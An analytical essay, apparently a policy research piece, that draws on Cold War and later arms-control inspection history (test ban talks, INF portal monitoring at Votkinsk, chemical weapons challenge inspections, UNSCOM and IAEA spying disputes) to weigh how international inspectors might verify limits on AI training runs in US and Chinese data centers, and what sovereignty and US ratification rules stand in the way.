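The last round of talks opened in Moscow on July 15, 1963. Khrushchev began by withdrawing his offer of two or three inspections, though he still accepted black boxes. Kennedy's envoy, Harriman, reported the conversation to Washington in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. When Harriman assured Khrushchev that the United States did not intend to spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat. Khrushchev answered that the cat would eat the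 bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on August 5, bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect them well enough from outside the other's territory. It provides for no inspections. The talks had lasted almost five years, but once the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, they finished the treaty in ten days.

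The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the arms race. In the month it was signed, the Pentagon and the US Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests. Most nuclear tests in history took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground.

### What was Khrushchev protecting?

Khrushchev usually said he was protecting his country from spies, and he had reason to worry. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador, noted that Khrushchev kept returning to the U-2 spy plane in a long conversation in July 1962 (State Department's *Editorial Note*). Khrushchev also thought the United States could eventually use inspections to see every Soviet missile base, since there weren't many. Kennedy conceded that a suspicious tremor might occur near a highly sensitive defense site.

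If each inspection covered 500 square kilometers, seven a year would have shown the Americans about 0.016 percent of Soviet territory. Khrushchev was also willing to admit foreign inspectors for other purposes. He offered Harriman an exchange of control posts at railway junctions, ports, airfields and main roads to guard against surprise attack, but said no when Harriman asked whether they would include missile bases. In March he had told the British ambassador that each side could send observers to the other's troops in Germany, according to Soviet records in Wettig's *Chruschtschows Westpolitik 1955 bis 1964* (2016). He seems to have been more concerned with keeping foreigners away from his missiles than with keeping inspectors out of the country.

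Thompson thought Khrushchev wanted to hide how weak he was even more than he wanted to keep the missiles' location secret. Khrushchev had boasted about Soviet rockets for years, but in 1961 he had only a handful that could reach the United States. The program had also suffered disasters, including an October 1960 explosion that, according to Time's *Special Section* on his memoirs, killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces and dozens of others. In retirement, Khrushchev himself said that he couldn't accept disarmament controls while the Americans were so far ahead. But he dictated those memoirs from memory, and the foreword to *Khrushchev Remembers* (1974) warns that they are full of evasions and distortions.

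Soviet military weakness explains the refusals of the late 1950s better than the one in 1963. By the fall of 1961, according to Wettig, American satellites had shown Washington that Khrushchev was bluffing, and he knew it. Washington now knew how few missiles he had, but he could still try to hide their exact locations, which mattered because a small force is easier to destroy in a surprise attack.

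The Soviet Union was also a closed society that controlled where both citizens and foreigners could travel. Its leaders didn't want an outside body to have any authority there, which helps explain why they demanded a veto over inspections. This must have made every concession harder, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Khrushchev offered a few inspections in 1960 and again in 1962.

Bargaining probably best explains Khrushchev's last refusal. He offered two or three inspections in December 1962 and none in July 1963, though Soviet society had not become more closed and American satellites were seeing more and more of his missiles. But the Americans had since turned down his offer and, as he saw it, humiliated him. He was also quarreling openly with China, whose leaders accused him of being soft on the West. Harriman, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, thought this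 quarrel was Khrushchev's main reason for wanting a treaty. Leaving out inspectors let him have one without seeming to give in.

The Soviet military may also have wanted to keep testing. After the Soviet Union resumed its tests in 1961, its negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said that his country couldn't let the United States keep its lead in weapons. A government that is behind can object to inspection to delay a ban that would keep it behind. But Soviet negotiators also proposed a complete ban without inspections, which would have stopped Soviet tests too, unless the government meant to cheat.

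### The American share

Parts of the American government didn't want a ban either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958) reported misgivings in the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, where officials wanted to develop smaller and cleaner weapons. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that even the existing informal pause in testing was endangering national security. Opponents could resist a ban without attacking it openly by asking for more inspections than Moscow would accept.

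American officials also understood that a Soviet refusal was useful to them. In the winter of 1958–59 Christian Herter, then the State Department's second-ranking official, agreed that the United States would look far better if the talks failed over controls than over the link between a test ban and general disarmament (State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*). In 1962, according to the State Department summary, Kennedy was fairly sure that Moscow would reject a British plan with fewer inspections than his own, and was inclined to go along with it so that the Soviets would take the blame. They did reject it. Kennedy did want a ban, so neither episode proves that the Americans were insincere, but a Soviet official who suspected a public-relations exercise would have been partly right.

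Kennedy needed two-thirds of the US Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few. Each inspection he gave up to satisfy Moscow could therefore lose him votes at home. He mentioned Congress's concern in his letter to Khrushchev, but added that inspections mattered to him for their own sake. In May 1963, 34 senators proposed avoiding the dispute over inspections with a ban that left out underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty that September by 80 votes to 19.

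Khrushchev didn't seem to understand this pressure, and Kennedy admitted that he didn't fully understand why inspections were so difficult for Khrushchev. Each leader had already conceded more than some of his own officials liked, and saw the other's refusal to compromise on the last few inspections as stubbornness.

### What had changed by 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August and offered to accept on-site inspection of a permanent ban. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, to let American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. By July they were running instruments at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometers from the site, and they then added two more stations nearby. Soviet scientists were to get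 similar access near the American test site in Nevada.

The stations were partly a demonstration, because the Soviet Union wasn't testing when they opened. When it resumed testing in 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests. But the seismologists learned that the region's hard rock carried signals unusually well, and their instruments detected chemical explosions of only 10 to 20 tons.

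The two governments went further with the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States hadn't ratified it, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately from a distance. On August 17 Soviet specialists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on September 14 American specialists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Each team placed a cable in a hole near the bomb and estimated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The experiment helped negotiators agree on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

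Gorbachev had less to hide than Khrushchev. The Soviet Union now had thousands of warheads that could reach the United States, and American satellites had been photographing its bases for a quarter of a century. He also needed to cut military spending and wanted a more open country. By 1988 his government had overruled its generals and admitted inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

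Even after the Soviet Union accepted inspectors, the talks didn't produce a complete test ban. The main obstacle was now President Ronald Reagan's administration, which wanted to go on testing for as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons. Governments didn't agree on a complete ban until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never come into force.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

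China today is less closed than the Soviet Union was in 1958, especially in AI, where American companies are more secretive than Chinese ones. An AI inspector would therefore face secrecy in both countries, and neither government could claim, as the Americans could in 1955, that it had little left to reveal. Khrushchev's complaint that nobody is truly neutral is likely to return in a new form. If Washington and Beijing each demand an equal say in what an AI inspector may report, as Moscow did when it proposed three administrators, either could block a report of its own violation.

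In AI, the leader and the laggard would probably also behave differently than they did in the test-ban talks, where the United States was ahead and asked for inspectors and the Soviet Union was behind and refused them. Visiting a suspected test site in Siberia would have taught the Americans nothing about building a better bomb, and visiting Nevada would have taught the Soviets little. The leader in AI has more to lose from inspection because an inspector could carry its methods to its rival. Daley adds that a country that expects a temporary lead to become permanent has little reason to join even a modest agreement to warn its rival of large training runs. If the American lead is only about three months, Washington may not expect it to become permanent. China might be more willing to sign, unless it had weakness to hide, as Khrushchev did.

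AI training is only partly detectable from abroad. Belfield describes a possible training run in 2030 that would use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Satellites would almost certainly detect the building, but no instrument abroad can detect the training run itself the way a seismograph detects an explosion.

Better seismometers also made nuclear tests steadily harder to hide, because a one-kiloton explosion in the same rock produces the same tremor every year. If the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year, a forbidden training run would need only about 1/240 as much compute after five years. Monitoring would have to improve quickly just to remain as effective.

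The least encouraging difference is that inspecting a data center would expose secrets more directly than inspecting a suspected test site. At a test site, the evidence was drilling equipment and radioactive gas, and Soviet secrets mostly lay along the route, so Kennedy could offer security measures for the journey. Escorts wouldn't help much in a data center, because the secrets are in the code that the inspector has come to read.

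The later experiments have encouraged engineers working on AI verification. Amodo (2026), in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, names the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration for its trial equipment, which taps the network cables of a rack of AI chips. The engineering comparison is fair, but in 1988 the American and Soviet governments each tested their instruments on the other's territory, and Chinese and American officials have not yet done anything similar in a data center.

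Khrushchev still accepted black boxes after he had ruled out every human visitor. The boxes recorded only ground motion, and Soviet engineers could have checked everything that left them, so an AI inspector resembles them less than it might seem to. The closest equivalent in a data center is a method Belfield describes, in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the work itself. A host might tolerate these challenges as Khrushchev tolerated the black boxes, but they would not show whether a run used a training method that MIRI's draft treaty forbids.

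## How did later treaties get inspectors in, and did the inspectors spy?

The United States and the Soviet Union first let each other's inspectors live on their territory under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. The Soviet Union had resisted on-site inspection until the mid-1980s but now accepted more of it than the United States had expected, so the American government had to decide how many Soviet inspectors it wanted.

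### Washington retreats from "anytime, anywhere"

American proposals to let inspectors visit any suspected site at short notice were nicknamed "anytime, anywhere." According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side accepted intrusive on-site inspection in principle at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. The following March, American negotiators put forward a draft treaty that included searches of undeclared sites. Soviet negotiators took up the idea and wanted the searches to cover private American factories and American bases in other countries too.

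The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and defense contractors now had to consider that Soviet officers might arrive at a secret aircraft plant with a few hours' notice. In August 1987 the administration dropped the demand. Officials explained that Moscow had just agreed to give up these missiles worldwide, and that a total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because a single missile proves a violation. That is true, but it hardly explains why Washington gave up searching undeclared sites, where a cheater would most likely hide missiles.

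The same thing happened in the chemical weapons talks. Vice President George Bush proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1984, the Soviet Union accepted them in August 1987, and by 1991 the United States was asking for weaker rules. Evidently, even an open society fears a rival's inspectors once it believes they will come. American support for inspecting Chinese data centers could also shrink if Beijing agreed and asked to inspect American ones.

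### Thirty inspectors at each factory gate

Under the final INF treaty, inspectors could visit only declared sites, but each side could also station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories. According to National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the American negotiators especially wanted this because of a factory at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow.

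Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, the most important missile that the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that it allowed. The two looked much alike in their canisters. According to the official American history, Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main difference was that the SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 meters long, while the SS-25 had three, the second 3.07 meters long. The inspectors' main task was to detect that 20-centimeter difference inside a closed canister.

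The American inspectors never entered the plant. They watched its exits around the clock, patrolled the fence, and could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. They could also look inside eight canisters of their choice each year. Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed that the Americans use imaging equipment.

A hypothetical example shows why Washington also wanted to image every missile. If five of the 50 missiles leaving the plant in a year were banned, eight random checks would have a 60 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one were banned, the chance would be 16 percent.

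The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, so for reciprocity it offered Soviet inspectors a plant in Magna, Utah, where Hercules had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, 400 to 500 vehicles entered or left the plant each week, and the inspectors used a tape and a measuring rod to check any cargo that might be a banned missile stage. The size limits for this check were at first 3.68 meters in length and 1.02 meters in diameter.

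The host governments closely controlled the inspectors. The Soviet inspectors lived in a new apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court but couldn't visit private homes. An American nurse wrote in 1992 that 30 people at Votkinsk lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask for permission to go out a full day ahead, often didn't get it, and always had an escort.

### The X-ray quarrel of 1990

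The American imaging equipment was a large X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage through the wall of the railcar. The two governments spelled out procedures for it in December 1989, and American technicians declared it ready in January. In February Soviet officials objected to the joint operating procedures, the radiation safety rules and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The objection to tape is easy to understand, since American analysts could have studied stored images of the newest Soviet mobile missile for years.

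According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American commander asked on March 1 to scan a railcar that held a missile. The Soviets refused, and both sides agreed to leave the car in the American compound while their governments talked. On March 9 the Soviets took the car away without a scan, and two more missiles left that day. Secretary of State James A. Baker III protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the measurement. CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

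Lifflander (2015) describes the dispute as a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The dispute stayed small partly because the inspectors had other ways to check. They opened the first canister and looked inside, and they measured the other two railcars by hand. A joint commission in Geneva had also been settling practical disputes since 1988. An AI inspector would need other ways to check and a similar commission even more, because engineers replace AI models every few months, and the host could object to each new version as the Soviets objected to CargoScan.

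The inspections continued until 2001, as the treaty provided, and no spying scandal at either plant interrupted them. They also helped later negotiators. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where more was at stake.

Inspectors at a data center couldn't simply copy the Votkinsk arrangement. A missile has to leave the factory to be useful and doesn't fit in a car, but a forbidden training run can start and finish inside the building, and an employee can carry the resulting model out in a pocket. A better place for the checkpoint would be the cables between small groups of chips. An instrument there could detect a large training run by its heavy traffic without examining the work inside each group, just as the Americans measured railcars without entering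 the plant.

### How a challenge inspection would work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the INF treaty because it covers undeclared sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared plants. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member state can also request a challenge inspection of any facility in another member state, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Under MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, each of the two main powers could block a search of its own sites.

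The host has some time to prepare. The table covers an undeclared site and follows the treaty text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the inspectors land | The host learns which site they want to see |
| 12 hours after they land | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
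| 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary they asked for or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours | The host brings them to the boundary |
| 108 hours | The host lets them inside |

If the two sides still disagree about the boundary after 72 hours of talks there, the host's version applies, but the host must still give some access to the area the accuser originally named.

Under managed access, the host can restrict what inspectors see inside to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. It may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances relevant to the treaty. It can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, or in exceptional cases let only one inspector into a room. The host has to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it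 hides has nothing to do with chemical weapons, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

The rules also bar citizens of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider adequate, and can't keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Some of these rules would suit data centers, especially random selection and an analysis that shows only whether something forbidden is present. Others would ruin an AI inspection. With the minimum notice, a host that used every permitted hour would have five days before anyone came in. Chemical residues can survive that long, but an operator could stop a training run and delete its records in minutes. The inspectors also can't search people who leave the site. Logging off the computers is a sensible precaution at a chemical plant,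 but it would hide nearly everything an AI inspector came to see.

### Why has nobody requested one?

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no request has become public since. Managed access during a challenge inspection is therefore untested against a government trying to hide something, although states have practiced it in exercises.

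The lack of requests doesn't mean that every member has complied. The OPCW has investigated suspected chemical attacks in Syria and sent special missions to Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere, but under arrangements other than challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that challenge inspections go unused when a suspected violator has a powerful patron. An accuser also takes risks. It may have to reveal how it knows about the site, the accused state may retaliate with a request of its own, and inspectors who find nothing will seem to clear the suspect. The paper therefore suggests that an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

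An automatic trigger would make an inspection seem less like an accusation, but the two governments would still have to agree beforehand on what counts as unusual, and each would want a trigger that flagged its rival's data centers but not its own.

Members can also weaken an inspectorate by not paying for it. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of missing American payments. An AI inspectorate funded mostly by the United States and China would be even more exposed, because either could cripple it by withholding money without openly leaving the treaty.

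### American spying through the UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had no spies or satellites of its own. Its success always depended on intelligence such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, as The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) explained. Governments, most importantly the United States, lent it most of its experts and much of its equipment.

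Iraqi officials often seemed to know where the inspectors would go next. In February 1996 UNSCOM began using US-supplied scanners to eavesdrop on the Iraqis who were hiding the weapons programs, according to unnamed sources in a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces for nearly three years, through equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. Its sources were American and UN officials.

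The Clinton administration confirmed this operation. American officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the search for weapons and denied working with UNSCOM to help overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

A second operation is harder to defend, and the evidence for it is less certain. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American technicians who installed and ran UNSCOM's equipment had also hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* stresses that, unlike in the first operation, UNSCOM reportedly didn't know and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering, said it was all meant to support UNSCOM,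 and wouldn't comment on whether UNSCOM had known.

It remains unclear which American agencies took part and how. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that newspapers and magazines disagreed on both points. They also thought the spying was meant to collect information for future bombing. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, just after the inspectors left, and hit sites used by Saddam's security forces. That fits the accusation, but it doesn't prove that they used intelligence from UNSCOM to choose the targets, since Washington had other sources.

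The United States obtained intelligence through the inspectors and probably also used their equipment for spying that UNSCOM hadn't approved. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. RFE/RL reported that France wanted a new system that didn't rely on officials lent by governments. The UN employed the staff of UNSCOM's successor directly, and that agency got into Iraq in November 2002, when Saddam was facing an American invasion.

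The two operations would need different remedies. In the first, the same radio traffic could reveal both where Iraq hid its weapons and who guarded Saddam, so even an honest inspector would have heard things that helped his enemies. A host can reduce that risk by keeping other secrets away from whatever it lets inspectors examine. In the second, the supplier of the equipment apparently built in another function, and Iraq couldn't take UN equipment apart to look for one. A host that accepts an AI inspector should insist on building the hardware itself or taking randomly chosen copies apart, though a hidden instruction in a large model would be much harder to find than an antenna.

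### Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Iran makes a similar accusation against the IAEA, with much less public evidence. On June 12, 2025, the agency's board declared that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon bombed Iranian nuclear sites as well. Iranian officials said the agency had given the attackers a pretext and passed secrets to Israel. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law and required its top security council to approve inspections.

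The agency later returned to some undamaged sites, but it has not had access to the bombed ones since June 2025. A second war, which the United States and Israel began in February 2026, halted most of the remaining inspections. When Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). But in August, Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded a new protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to the state broadcaster (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)).

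Eslami repeated the spying charge in November, saying that Grossi had become "one of our enemies" and was passing information to Iran's other enemies. The agency didn't immediately reply, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Its public response has mostly been about access. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that access was Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

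At an IAEA board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade. As of November 30, Iran was still rejecting the agency's inspection demands and wanted it to condemn the US-Israeli strikes, according to ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

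Iran hasn't published convincing proof that inspectors passed secrets to Israel. Its enemies also didn't need inspectors to find the main targets, because an Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002 and Western governments exposed the one at Fordow in 2009. But the agency openly sends its findings to a 35-nation board that includes the United States. Those findings covered how much enriched uranium Iran had and what was happening at each plant, so an attacker could have used them without recruiting an inspector.

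Iran may also be using the charge as an excuse, since inspectors might find that it is hiding the uranium. But a country at risk of another attack has reason to conceal where its remaining material is, whether or not it wants a bomb. The same problem would arise if inspectors reported to a government that might later bomb the AI data centers they had inspected. Hiding the inspectors' raw data from that government would help, but it would still learn if they concluded that a forbidden project was under way, and that conclusion might provoke the attack.

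### Who usually inspects whom?

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre has collected 99 verification mechanisms from just over 30 arms control agreements signed between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the parties did the checking themselves in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties. In multilateral treaties, the parties did the checking in 53 percent of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty did it in 26 percent, and an existing outside body did it in 21 percent.

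A US–Chinese agreement would therefore probably begin with American and Chinese inspectors rather than a neutral agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that two states can manage mutual inspections, but hundreds of separate arrangements among many states would be hard to coordinate. Mutual inspection also lets each rival choose the people it relies on. With an AI inspector, each government might run its own copy of the software, or the two might build one together and each check it.

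Institutions ran only about a fifth of all mechanisms in the data, but they conducted 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which are used when somebody suspects cheating. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an inspector's credibility matters most in a dispute. They advise beginning with bilateral government oversight of AI laboratories and building an international inspectorate over time, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a global AI treaty would need its own inspectorate from the start.

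I would not read the percentages as measures of success, because they count treaty provisions rather than inspections that took place. The chemical treaty, for example, allows challenge inspections, but none has ever happened. Most of the bilateral mechanisms probably come from a few American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties, so the 58 mechanisms reflect far fewer than 58 independent decisions. The data also leave out every agreement that failed because a state refused inspectors.

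Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that a competitor could hire a human inspector who had read a company's code. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This may favor using an AI inspector, which couldn't take the job, though someone might still copy what it had learned.

### Which protections worked?

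The best protection at Votkinsk was that the inspectors needed only a length and a diameter. The two governments could therefore agree on equipment that measured these and keep the inspectors outside the factory. The Soviets could examine the equipment before its first use. They also had their own inspectors in Utah, whom they would have lost if they had expelled the Americans. When the equipment caused a dispute, engineers could fix the procedures without reopening the treaty.

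Having a neutral organization run the inspections was much weaker protection in Iraq, where governments with a stake in the outcome supplied the staff and equipment. Rules limiting how inspectors could use their information also failed there, because Iraq couldn't check who was listening. UNSCOM's successor employed its inspectors directly, which addresses divided loyalties but doesn't reveal a hidden antenna. In Iran's case, no confidentiality rule could have stopped governments on the IAEA's board from using the agency's official conclusions.

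Most of the protections used at Votkinsk could apply to an AI inspector that only counted operations or measured traffic. An inspector that read code to judge training methods would be closer to UNSCOM, which had reason to look almost anywhere because it had to find out what Iraq was hiding.

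## What do sovereignty, ratification and domestic law put in the way?

An AI inspector that leaked nothing would remove most fear of espionage, but a government could still refuse it on grounds of sovereignty. A sovereign state has supreme authority on its territory, so no foreign official may search a building there without its permission. An inspection treaty would give that permission years in advance, either to a rival or to an agency in which the rival has a vote.

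### What a state would give up

Inspectors might have powers beyond inspection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, would create an international agency that could make a government move its AI chips into fewer buildings, where they would be easier to monitor. The agency could also halt a training run that seemed to be producing worrying abilities. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately tighten the limit on training runs for 30 days, and a 15-member council could then keep the new limit in force by majority vote. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could outvote the United States and China together. MIRI's own draft avoids this by giving those two countries a veto, which leaves every other country with less say.

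American courts might not enforce a limit that changed in this way. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, were not binding law in the United States. It did so partly to avoid the constitutional problem of letting an international body make American law. Congress might therefore have to approve each new training limit or authorize an American agency to adopt it.

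Identical rules can also burden two countries differently. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of large AI systems, and China had about 15 percent. If inspectors went wherever the chips were, most inspectors would be in the United States. Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement they propose would mean giving up the American lead in AI.

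Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. If they are right about Beijing, the United States has more reason to want inspectors in China. But they think meaningful verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and an inspector would have nothing to count. They note that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote that part of the article. This is a good argument against limits on how people use models, but a weaker one against limits on training, because inspectors can count chips and operations.

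A state might also accept a greater loss of sovereignty in return for fewer inspectors. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers giving one international body a monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. The paper also finds no clear historical case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is discouraging even for plans that stop short of a monopoly.

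### Is signing a treaty a loss of sovereignty?

The usual reply is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to a treaty. The classic authority is the *Wimbledon* case. In 1921 Germany turned the British steamer, which was carrying munitions to Poland, away from the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. The world court of the time ruled against Germany in 1923 and called the right to enter into international engagements "an attribute of State sovereignty".

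This view has a lot of merit, because a state that could never bind itself would have nothing to offer in return for another state's promises. A host that admits inspectors gets to send its own in return, and it can usually withdraw from the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows a member to withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

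But Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war, under threat of invasion. The draft AI treaty would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out, so a small country's consent might not be very free either. The United States and China could refuse more easily. Their difficulty is that joining would mean consenting to decisions nobody has made yet, such as next year's training limit. Withdrawal would restore their authority over their data centers, but inspectors would still know what they had learned there, and a country that had paused its training for five years couldn't recover the lost time.

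The reply also assumes that a state can consent as a single person would. In practice, a president or party leader signs the agreement, other people have to approve it, and the data center usually belongs to a company that took no part in the negotiations.

### How the United States would approve an inspection treaty

Under the American Constitution, the president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 attend, 34 can stop it. A treaty alone usually doesn't give officials the power to search a company, so both houses of Congress also have to pass an implementing law. In the Senate, opponents can normally delay such a law indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end debate.

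A president who couldn't get 67 senators to vote for the agreement might ask both houses to approve it by ordinary majorities. Congress approved the Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers, this way in 1972. A 1961 law allows limits on American armaments either by treaty or by legislation. However, the U.S. Senate (1997) declared that it intended to consider militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments only as treaties. A president could argue that a commercial AI model isn't an armament, but this would be hard to defend while the Pentagon runs the same models on its classified networks.

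The president could also make a deal alone, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015. During the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018. Such a deal might be enough for a short trial at a government laboratory or a volunteer company. It wouldn't let anyone search an unwilling company, and Beijing would have to consider whether it would outlast the president who made it.

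### The Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997

Senators don't object to foreign inspectors in principle. In May 1988 they voted 93 to 5 to approve the INF Treaty, which let Soviet inspectors live in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention was harder to approve because its inspectors would visit private companies across the country and could come from almost any member state.

In 1996 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* recommended approving the Chemical Weapons Convention with 7 conditions and 11 declarations. The White House withdrew the treaty that September, on the day of the planned vote, because the treaty didn't have the 67 votes it needed. One amendment under discussion would have kept the United States out until the head of American intelligence certified that his agencies could monitor the treaty with high confidence. A speaker in the Congressional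 Record (1996) called this an impossible standard because a government can make chemical weapons with simple equipment in a small space.

The Chemical Weapons Convention came back to the Senate in April 1997, days before it was due to enter into force with or without the United States. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1997), Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called it unverifiable. He also complained that inspectors from China and Iran could "rifle through" American companies' confidential papers, question their employees and take samples, which an American police officer couldn't do without a warrant.

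Helms had agreed on 28 conditions with the administration and with Joe Biden, the committee's senior Democrat. Several of them restrict inspections in the United States:

- If an owner refuses entry, officials must get a warrant. A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant, and a challenge inspection needs a criminal one based on probable cause.
- No sample collected in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.
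- If an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and causes it a loss, the United States withholds half its annual dues until the organization lifts the leaker's immunity or the company is satisfied.
- Nothing in the treaty requires or authorizes anything that the Constitution forbids, "as interpreted by the United States".

Five more conditions remained in dispute. One would have barred all inspectors from countries that supported terrorism or had broken American nonproliferation law. Biden replied that other governments would then bar every American inspector, and that the treaty already let Washington reject individual inspectors (Congressional Record). Another would have required high confidence in detecting one ton of illegal chemical agent within a year. Biden pointed out that Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against each other without changing the course of their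 war. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be to demand high confidence in finding 32 hidden H100s, since that many could reach MIRI's upper threshold in a year.

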